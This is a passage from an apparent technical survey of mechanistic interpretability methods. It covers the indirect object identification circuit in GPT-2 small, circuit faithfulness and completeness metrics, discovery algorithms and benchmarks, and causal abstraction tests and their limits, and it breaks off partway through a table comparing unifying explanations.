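Much of the later work builds on *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, supplies the last word of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They called the task indirect object identification because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

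"Interpretability in the Wild" (Wang et al., 2022) traced how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence, working backwards from the output. It used path patching to find the attention heads that affected the logits directly, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

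When the model reaches the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to (draw information from) the first "John" and record its position. *Induction heads* supply the same position indirectly, using *previous token heads*, which have already marked the word after the first "John" as following that name. At the end of the sentence, four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, "John") use this information to make three *name mover heads* attend less to "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whichever name they attend to into the output. Two *negative name mover heads* instead lower the logit of the name they attend to, which may keep the model from being overconfident. Eight *backup name mover heads* take over the copying if the regular ones stop working.

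Wang and colleagues tested these descriptions separately. For example, to check whether the name mover heads copy names, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The study also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) the same average when only the circuit C runs normally.

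Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces what the full model does. Wang and colleagues measured it as |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap between the full model's score and the circuit's. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's score of 3.56, so they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

Many researchers now use a ratio instead:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

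Here F(∅) is the logit difference with every component ablated. Suppose the logit difference between "Anna" and "Tom" is 3 in the full model, −2 with everything ablated and 2.5 with only the circuit running. The circuit scores 4.5/5, or 0.9. The ratio can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that reduce the logit difference. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit that scored 3.48, which is a worse match to the model than a score of 0.9.

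A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. To test this, researchers remove the same set of heads K from the circuit C and the full model M, then compare their task performance, F. The incompleteness score |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer and needs only one. A circuit containing one route is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing that route from both leaves nothing in the circuit, while the model performs as before.

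Minimality requires every component v in the circuit to matter once some set K has been removed, meaning that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Removing K first allows a backup head to count as necessary. Every head in the circuit passed, but the threshold was low, since some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

The criteria conflict. The whole network is perfectly faithful and complete, but not minimal. If a researcher trims the model with two routes by removing any part whose loss changes nothing, she'll delete one route and then have to keep the other. The result is faithful and has no unnecessary parts, but is incomplete. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads, and its gap from the model was only 0.1, so it was at least as faithful as their full circuit. But it fell much further behind the model when they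 removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model.

The full circuit did well on those checks but failed a harder one. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so the researchers also used a search that added heads to K one at a time to maximise the incompleteness score. The score reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The smaller circuit did about as badly. Wang and colleagues could not explain most of the sets the search found, which mixed heads from several classes.

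Later studies often use a check that takes less compute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ablates the circuit itself and compares the result with ablating the whole model. This tests only one subset, the one where K is the entire circuit. Even this check can be harder to pass than faithfulness. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), 14 of 16 circuits with 20 neurons each scored at least 0.95 for faithfulness, but ablating the circuit cut the probability of the right token at least fivefold in only 11. The paper attributes the difference to redundant pathways.

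### How algorithms choose the edges

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated much of it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it substitutes the value from the corrupted input and measures how far the model's output probabilities shift. If the shift is smaller than a threshold the researcher chooses, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The paper reports that ACDC recovers most of a circuit that other researchers had found by hand. A later review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), goes further and credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits.

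ACDC deletes edges one at a time, so it can fail on the model with two routes, as just described. It is also slow because it runs the model at least once per edge, and even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It takes the slope of the metric with respect to each activation and multiplies it by the difference between the activation's clean and corrupted values. The estimate is poor when the slope changes between those values. Suppose a later component outputs *a* − 4 when the activation *a* is above 4, and zero otherwise. Changing *a* from 2 to 5 raises the output by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Integrated gradients refines the method by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. With slopes taken at 2.6, 3.2, 3.8, 4.4 and 5, the average is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.4 × 3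 = 1.2, much closer to the true effect of 1.

Other algorithms learn a mask, which has a number for each edge that sets how much of the edge's normal value passes through. Training adjusts these numbers to preserve the model's output, while a penalty pushes as many of them as possible towards zero. This takes edges' joint effects into account, whereas attribution patching scores each edge as if it were the only one to change. With any of these algorithms, the researcher still has to decide how small the circuit should be.

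### How the circuit's standing has changed

Researchers soon began using the indirect object identification circuit as a known answer for testing discovery algorithms. The circuit is now so well known that the language model GPT-5 describes its main classes of heads in an answer included in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). GPT-5 wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues, who were at Redwood Research and Berkeley. An AI agent that reports this circuit may therefore be recalling it rather than discovering it.

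Meanwhile, two studies from 2024 made the circuit look less secure as an answer key. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random sentence, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a sentence should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
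- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

Two circuits that researchers had built into tiny models passed all three tests. The indirect object identification circuit failed all three, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges with little loss. Even so, it was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

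Failing the equivalence test is only weak evidence against a circuit. The test measures how often the circuit does better than the model, not by how much, so a circuit that fell short by a hundredth of a logit on every sentence would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence in a circuit's favour, because a pass only means that the researchers found no difference, and they did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

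In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then varied the method on the indirect object identification circuit, which Wang and colleagues had specified by its edges but tested by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median faithfulness score rose to well over 100%. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with values from other inputs rather than with averages, and when they ablated at every word position. Some combinations of settings gave scores below zero.

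The circuit's score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. On real sentences the percentages varied far more, and a few were in the tens of thousands. So a circuit that matches the model on average may match it poorly on many individual sentences.

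Some of these disagreements arise because different ablations test different things. Mean ablation over sentences that all call for a name tests only the choice between names, whereas zero ablation also requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name. Miller and colleagues showed this on tiny models whose correct circuits they could work out in advance. Three discovery algorithms seemed to make mistakes when the correct circuit was defined by zero ablation, but all three recovered it perfectly when it was defined by the kind of ablation the algorithms used.

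A researcher can choose an ablation to suit the question, but can also choose one that makes the test easy to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less complete and less satisfying to read. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several checks instead of a single faithfulness score, partly because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-discovery methods.

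A circuit's score also depends on the sentences used to test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used attribution patching on GPT-2 and kept 5% of the edges. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored −0.62 on sentences with three. It had scored only 0.07 on the original sentences, though, so the result reflects a poor circuit as much as a failure to generalise.

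### Mahale's study of analytic choices

In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale measured how far two competent analysts could disagree about the same behaviour. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation describing the system's general logic. A circuit could supply part of that description, but Mahale argues that the filing is worth little if a second analyst with the same model and software would file an incompatible one.

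The study again used GPT-2 small and indirect object identification. It varied seven choices:

- the objective that the discovery algorithm optimises
- the kind of ablation
- the corrupted inputs
- the evaluation metric
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size
- the form of the prompt
- the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale pre-registered the analysis plan before running the experiment. One of the seven objectives crashed in every run, leaving 15,840 of the planned 18,480 combinations of settings. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour is mainly located in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involves.

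Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, because in the other 52.3% no circuit met the threshold. Two statements drawn at random from these differed 73.2% of the time. In the most common statement (41.1%), the behaviour was in early layers and spread over many components. In the next most common (28.5%), it was in late layers and in few components. The median overlap between circuits was only 4% of their edges, though this is more than the roughly 0.3% expected for two random circuits of the median size (200 of 32,491 edges).

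Agreeing on one setting in advance would not solve the problem, because fixing even the most influential one, the evaluation metric, lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%. The disagreement comes mostly from analysts' decisions, since changing the sample of prompts made almost no difference.

Differences in circuit size account for much of the headline disagreement rate. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and dropped size from the statement, disagreement fell to 27.1%. Size also distorts the comparison with chance. When circuits of all sizes were pooled, random circuits seemed to agree with each other more than discovered ones did, because any large random circuit touches nearly every component and so yields the same statement. Among circuits of the same size, discovered ones disagreed 27.5% of the time and random ones 42.3%. Discovered circuits therefore give some information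 about the model, but not enough to fix even the rough location of the behaviour.

The 73.2% figure probably overstates how much careful analysts would differ. About a third of the surviving circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits got only about half of the examples right, so an analyst who saw that result would be unlikely to accept them as explanations. One of the four metrics also supplied 52% of the surviving circuits. But even among circuits with 2,000 edges, 57% of pairs gave different statements.

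Another possible defence is that the circuits have different components but compute the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues argue this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), where they varied the inputs while keeping the task fixed. All 75 of their circuits beat 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. The pairs agreed on 60% of examples, hardly more than chance would produce given their accuracy. The results do not necessarily conflict, because changing the inputs is different from changing the ablation or the metric, which can change the question being tested.

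Mahale, the sole author, studied one model and one task, and the paper describes a second pre-registered study, on Pythia-160m, that had not yet been run. The 73.2% may therefore not apply to other models. Still, a circuit reported for this much-studied example would need to come with the settings that produced it and some indication of how much other reasonable settings change the result.

### Benchmark scores

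A fair comparison of discovery methods requires testing them all with the same settings. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced the public Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the tasks, the corrupted inputs and the metric. Each method must supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. The benchmark then averages how far the circuits' faithfulness ratios are from 1, so a perfect score is 0.

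The table gives scores for Llama-3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights and is the largest model in the benchmark. The scores come from a competition reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025). The leaderboard has stayed open since then.

| Task | Best method | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.01 | 0.74 |
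| Two-digit addition and subtraction | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| School science questions, easy set | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| School science questions, challenge set | 0.18 | 0.74 |

The methods find much better circuits than chance would, but they do worse on the science questions than on the simpler tasks. The competition entries improved results mainly on the smaller models. On Llama, no entry beat the attribution methods that Mueller and colleagues had already tested, though few entrants ran their methods on it. Patching every edge exactly, which might be expected to work best, scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, another small model, for the same task. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow, and that testing edges separately may not predict what happens when many are missing together.

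A method can score near zero even if its smallest circuits don't reproduce the behaviour, because circuits with more than a tenth of the edges make up nine tenths of the range over which the benchmark averages. A method whose circuits recovered none of the behaviour at 1% of the edges and all of it from 2% upwards would score about 0.015. The benchmark also measures only faithfulness and size, so a circuit that leaves out a redundant route can do well. For a more direct check, Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked that circuit's edges above other edges 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

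### What a circuit leaves unexplained

A circuit that passes these tests identifies parts that make a difference to a particular contrast, such as "Mary" rather than "John". Algorithms that find circuits usually output only a list of edges. Wang and colleagues also described what the heads do, which let them predict a failure. If the model finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

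The circuit account covers only attention heads. GPT-2 small also has layers of neurons between its attention layers, and the model can't do the task when all of these after the first are ablated. The account treats these layers as background. It also doesn't explain why training produced these heads rather than others, such as a single head that compares the names directly.

Tests on 15 sentence templates also cannot show what the same heads do on other text. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences of text, but in this circuit they help to signal where a name first occurred, so a head's role in one task does not reliably predict its role in another. The results may not carry over to other models either. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the same model, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the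 answer, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names.

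## Testing whether the network runs a proposed algorithm

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as running an algorithm that finds the name that occurs twice, suppresses it and copies the other one. A circuit could reproduce the model's output without following this algorithm, so a high faithfulness score does not show that the circuit follows it. To test this, researchers change one step of the algorithm, change the matching part of the network, and check whether the algorithm's output and the network's output change in the same way.

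The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) build on Woodward's and Pearl's accounts of causal explanation to ask when an algorithm simple enough for people to follow is a faithful simplification of a network's complete arithmetic, rather than just a plausible story. Scientists have used the same theory to relate detailed and simplified models of the weather, the brain and epidemics.

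### What a match requires

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and never makes a mistake. A researcher proposes that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. But it might instead compute b + c first, or add all three at once. These algorithms give the same output for every input, so the researcher cannot tell from the network's answers alone which one it uses.

To make her proposal testable, she writes the algorithm as a causal model with the rules S = a + b and output = S + c. She then assigns a group of network components to each variable, with each component in at most one group. She also defines a map from each group's activations to the values of its variable.

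A variable's value may lie in a relation between activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a hand-built network that compares two pairs of items. It should answer yes if the items match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. Two of its hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are numbers standing for the items in the first pair. Both units are 0 if the items are the same, and one is positive if they differ. The map therefore assigns the two units the value "same" when their activations are equal and "different" otherwise. Neither unit is enough by itself, because it can be 0 whether the items are the same or different.

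The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if two procedures always agree. In one, the researcher intervenes on some groups of components, lets the network finish, and translates its activations into values of the algorithm's variables. In the other, she translates the intervention first, makes it on the algorithm, and runs that. In symbols:

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates activations into variables. The separate groups of components show where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement does not show that by itself.

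### Swapping a value in both systems

Researchers seldom know the maps in advance, so they use interchange interventions, which are activation patches made on the network and the algorithm at once. For the adding network, the researcher takes a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). On the source input, S is 4 + 5 = 9. If she puts this value into the algorithm's base run, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. She then copies the activations of the components she assigned to S from the network's source run into its base run. The network should also output 12, although without the patch it outputs 6 for the base input and 15 for the source input.

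If her proposal is wrong, the output will usually be a different number. The table shows what happens if the chosen component holds something other than what she proposed.

| What the component holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b, as proposed | 12 | 12 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| b + c | 12 | 14 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 17 |

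With the original source, a component that holds b + c passes by accident, because 1 + 11 is also 12. It would fail with most other sources, so researchers try many random pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If all the numbers were random digits from 0 to 9, this component would score only about 7%. In a task with two equally common answers, guessing would score 50%.

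Trained networks often spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds 2S + c and another holds S − 2c. Their activations are 9 and −3 on the base input, and 24 and −3 on the source input. Swapping the first neuron gives an output of 15 and swapping the second gives 6, so neither swap produces the predicted 12. But twice the first neuron plus the second depends only on S. If the researcher changes the activations along that direction alone, to match its value on the source input, they become 21 and 3, and the later layers compute 12.

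Distributed alignment search looks for such directions automatically. The researcher decides how many directions to swap, and an algorithm learns a rotation of activation space so that swapping them produces the predicted outputs. She then tests the rotation on new pairs of inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on the task with two pairs of items, no sets of neurons matched the proposed variables, but directions found by rotating the activation space did.

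Interchange intervention accuracy is a weaker test than causal abstraction because it compares only the final outputs of the algorithm and the network. In a comparison of such tests on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Erik Jenner and co-authors point out that an algorithm with invented steps can score 100%. For example, a researcher could add a useless variable, D = a − b, to the algorithm and assign it to a neuron that later layers ignore. Swapping D changes neither output, so D passes, even if the neuron has nothing to do with a − b. Full causal abstraction would also require a map from the neuron's activations to a − b.

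A low score can also be misleading. Two simulations of a double pendulum that round their numbers differently will soon diverge, even if they follow the same equations. Jenner and co-authors observe that one simulation would score very poorly as a description of the other on a test of final outputs, while a test of each step would show only small errors.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research developed a related test, called causal scrubbing, in which researchers make only replacements that should leave the output alone if the hypothesis is right. For the adding network, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

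1. Choose an input, such as (1, 2, 3), for which S is 3.
2. Find another input with the same S, such as (0, 3, 8), and copy the activation of the component assigned to S from that run.
3. Give every component that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant its activation on a random input.
4. Repeat for many inputs, and check that the average output has not changed.

The output stays at 6 if the component holds S and becomes 1 + 11 = 12 if it holds b + c. The full procedure also copies the components separately for each path through the network, so researchers can feed different inputs into different paths. This makes some tests stricter, but the number of copies can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

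Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction give different results for an extreme hypothesis, on which every component matters and stores all the information it receives. When a network adds the numbers in the input (1, 2, 3), no other input contains all the same information, so causal scrubbing allows no replacements. The network's output therefore stays the same and the hypothesis passes, even though it does not explain how the network adds. Causal abstraction requires the algorithm to give the same output as the network. The hypothesis fails this test because its final variable holds 1, 2 and 3, whereas the network outputs 6.

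Averages can also hide errors that a stricter test would catch. If the correct outputs for two inputs are 6 and 12 and scrubbing swaps them, the average is still 9. Jenner and co-authors nevertheless expect the tests to give similar results much of the time. They doubt that researchers should always want the strictest test, since passing it may require a larger explanation. None of these tests penalises size, so a neuron-by-neuron copy of the network counts as a perfect causal abstraction of it, though it is as useless to a reader as a full trace of the network's arithmetic.

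### Several explanations can pass

A proposed algorithm that passes the test is more convincing if no rival could also pass. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out all others except those equivalent to it.

The test does not single out one algorithm even for the adding network. Suppose one of its layers just holds a, b and c in three neurons, and the next layer adds them all at once. A rotation can still find a direction for a + b in the earlier layer. Swapping along it turns (1, 2, 3) into (4, 5, 3), and the output is 12, as the algorithm with S predicts. The prediction will hold for every pair of inputs. But algorithms that start with b + c or a + c also score 100% in this layer. The swaps show that the output depends on a and b only through their sum, but not that the network adds a and b before it adds c.

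Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured the problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They kept the behaviour and the criteria fixed, so the explanations could not differ merely because analysts had chosen different settings, as they could in Mahale's study of circuits.

Researchers have tested two search strategies. In "where-then-what", they first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. In "what-then-where", they first propose an algorithm and then look for parts of the network that match its variables under interchange interventions.

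One network that Méloux and colleagues studied had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute this function, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations of each circuit's neurons. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, 45,543 in total. The researchers also tried the opposite strategy, starting from algorithms and looking for ways to map them onto the network. They tried only two algorithms, but both fitted the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

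A single neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we set the boundary at 1.5. The totals probably exaggerate how many deeply different explanations there are, because Méloux and colleagues allowed only variables with two values. If a variable could take three values, we could say that this neuron counts the inputs that are 1, and we would not have to choose between OR and AND. But other explanations in the totals place the same step in different neurons, and allowing more values would not remove that conflict.

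When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match of algorithm to neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers searched only the sparser circuits. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer neurons idle, but the decrease levelled off after four gates.

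Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, so they searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each circuit works when the earlier layers are left intact, so the whole network has at least that many.

These are toy networks on toy tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to explain why. Choosing the sparsest explanation did not solve the problem in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different algorithm. The question matters in practice because researchers have proposed rival algorithms for the same kind of network trained on group multiplication.

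### With an unrestricted map, any algorithm fits

A rotation is a fairly simple map from activations to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens if researchers allow any map that they can reverse, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task then passes the interchange test on every network that meets five conditions:

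- The possible inputs form a list, even if an endless one, as all strings of text do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- For each possible output, every layer has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has enough components, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second condition before training if the arithmetic is exact. The third can fail in theory, but earlier work suggests that it rarely does in practice.

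The theorem holds, roughly, because the map can do the algorithm's computation. Each activation identifies the input that produced it, so a sufficiently complicated map can in effect look up what the algorithm would output after any swap. It can then turn the swapped values back into an activation from which the later layers produce that output. The match is perfect, but we learn nothing from it about how the network gets its answers.

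Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in philosophy when they argued that, on a loose definition of computation, almost any physical object runs almost any program. David Chalmers answered that an object runs a program only if its parts also have the same causal structure as the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard read the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it applies to a definition that already includes this causal requirement.

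Sutter and colleagues also learned such maps in practice, using neural networks that can run backwards. On the task with two pairs of items, rotations fitted the proposed algorithm much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would suggest that the variables are no longer there in a usable form. The more complicated maps fitted it almost perfectly in every layer. They even scored above 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

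The researchers then studied indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the first or second name is repeated, then outputs the other name. On models with random weights, which cannot do the task, the complicated maps reached 100%. These models do not meet the theorem's last condition, so the maps must have learned the task themselves. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated map scored nearly 100% throughout training. A linear map's score rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

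An untrained network is therefore a useful control, like Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels. If the same search scores equally well on random weights, the score on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues could not fit every algorithm they tested. One that copies the first item into its intermediate variable scored about 50% with every kind of map. They attribute this to maps that were too small, and a perfect map may exist even if it is hard to learn.

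### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear functions, to which their theorem does not apply, when the researcher has reason to believe that the network stores a variable linearly. Researchers have found that language models store many variables linearly, and in 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly. However, small recurrent networks have stored sequences of symbols non-linearly.

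Tests that use linear maps can also suggest that a network runs an algorithm it does not run. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a false rule of English in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". A language model may have one direction in activation space that separates "man" from "woman" and another that makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear map can connect the two, so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb. The researchers found such a map in Pythia-1b, although the model does not use gender to choose the verb's number. They call the result a parasite feature. It resembles the dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues described, but here the model may use both directions for other purposes.

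Nobody would propose the gender rule, so a parasite of that kind does little harm. An example from arithmetic is more troubling. If Llama-3.1 8B stores a variable for carrying the one when it adds 27 and 64, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations, but the swaps worked well when Sutter, Yao and colleagues also let the map stretch and skew two of the rotated directions.

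But the model seems to make little use of the two directions they found. Removing them reduced its accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components might have compensated for the loss, so the researchers also moved activations around the plane formed by the two directions and recorded the model's answers. Activations for sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the other. They ran the same test on a genuine feature, whether the subject of an ordinary English sentence is singular or plural. There, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues conclude that high swap accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. They add that the model might still represent the carry in some other, non-linear way.

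The swaps alone cannot justify preferring a linear map to a contorted one. If both score 100%, either map lets the researcher fully control the network in the terms of her algorithm and answer every what-if question that the algorithm raises. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this. They write that the contorted map "looks impeccable" on a purely interventionist account, so any objection to it must rest on something else. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that every such fact explains much.

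One can defend linear maps on causal grounds. A layer first multiplies its incoming activations by weights, which is a linear operation, so it can use a linearly stored variable immediately. This is a good reason to try linear maps first, but a weaker reason to try only those, because the layer then applies non-linear operations, and the network as a whole can use variables that no linear map would find. The argument also doesn't explain why researchers should accept maps that rotate the activations but distrust maps that stretch them, which are also linear.

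The restriction therefore depends at least partly on simplicity, which was supposed to belong to the unification account of explanation. The claim "This network runs that algorithm, under some map" fails Kitcher's stringency requirement when any map is allowed. Limiting the map makes the claim stringent, because it would then be false of many networks. The limit also resembles Kitcher's reply about the flagpole's shadow, which ruled out properties that have only a label in common.

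Researchers would still have to decide how much simplicity to require. They had the same dispute earlier over classifiers that read information from activations. Some proposed measuring a classifier's description length, and others proposed reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, but they never agreed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity for causal abstraction either.

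### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

A map that has only memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a complicated map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they tested it on sentences with another set. They conclude that generalisation should play a crucial part in causal abstraction.

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that much of the point of an explanation is to predict behaviour on new inputs. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation (both pairs match, or neither does). If she does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also be able to do it with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. The three also cite work on language models in which researchers located variables with linear maps and used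 them to predict how well the model would do on variants of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

How much this requirement excludes depends on how much the new inputs differ from the training examples. In the main experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, the complicated maps worked on held-out test examples because these came from the same source as the training examples. The parasite features also passed on held-out examples. A more demanding test would change something irrelevant to the algorithm, such as the names, the wording or the currency. Even then, a parasite could pass if the model separates men from women in the same way in every kind of sentence. Success on new inputs is good evidence that the map captures a regularity in the network's activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses that regularity.

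### Accepting more than one explanation

Perhaps researchers should stop expecting a single answer. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. Physicists already accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, a researcher who only wants to turn 6 into 12 in the adding network need not care whether it adds a and b first.

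Explanations that are equivalent for one purpose may differ for another. Two algorithms can give the same output on every input researchers have tried but differ on a new one. They can also imply different results from further training, or different places to edit to remove a behaviour. A researcher who accepts several explanations should therefore say for what purpose they are equivalent and report what they have in common. For the layer that holds a, b and c, she could report that the output depends only on their total, which is true whichever two numbers the network adds first.

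This approach still needs some limit on the map. Without one, the class of acceptable explanations includes every algorithm that performs the task, so saying that the network runs one of them adds nothing to saying that it performs the task.

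## Testing whether an explanation unifies

Causal abstraction takes no account of how much an explanation assumes or how many separate facts it covers. Kitcher's account of unification depends on exactly those two things. He had sciences such as genetics in mind, but a reader can apply his criteria to a published interpretability result in five steps:

1. List the facts that the explanation covers, each with its contrast.
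2. List the patterns that it uses to derive them.
3. Count both.
4. For each pattern, name an observation that would contradict it.
5. Use the patterns to predict something that nobody used in forming the explanation, and check it.

### Counting patterns and conclusions

Suppose that a language model shows six behaviours:

- It has read a list of random words containing "fork seven blue", and it continues "fork seven" with "blue".
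- It repeats a phone number from earlier in the text once the first digits appear.
- It repeats a song's chorus after the opening words.
- It reproduces an odd misspelling from earlier in the text.
- It continues the sentence about Anna and Tom with "Anna".
- It completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

Here are three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Patterns | Behaviours derived | What would contradict it |
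|---|---|---|---|
| A separate rule for each behaviour | 6 | 6 | A failure of any rule |
| A repeat rule for the first four, a rule about names, and a stored fact about the Colosseum | 3 | 6 | A failure of any rule, including the repeat rule on new text |
| "The model continues text as its training taught it to" | 1 | 6 | Nothing |

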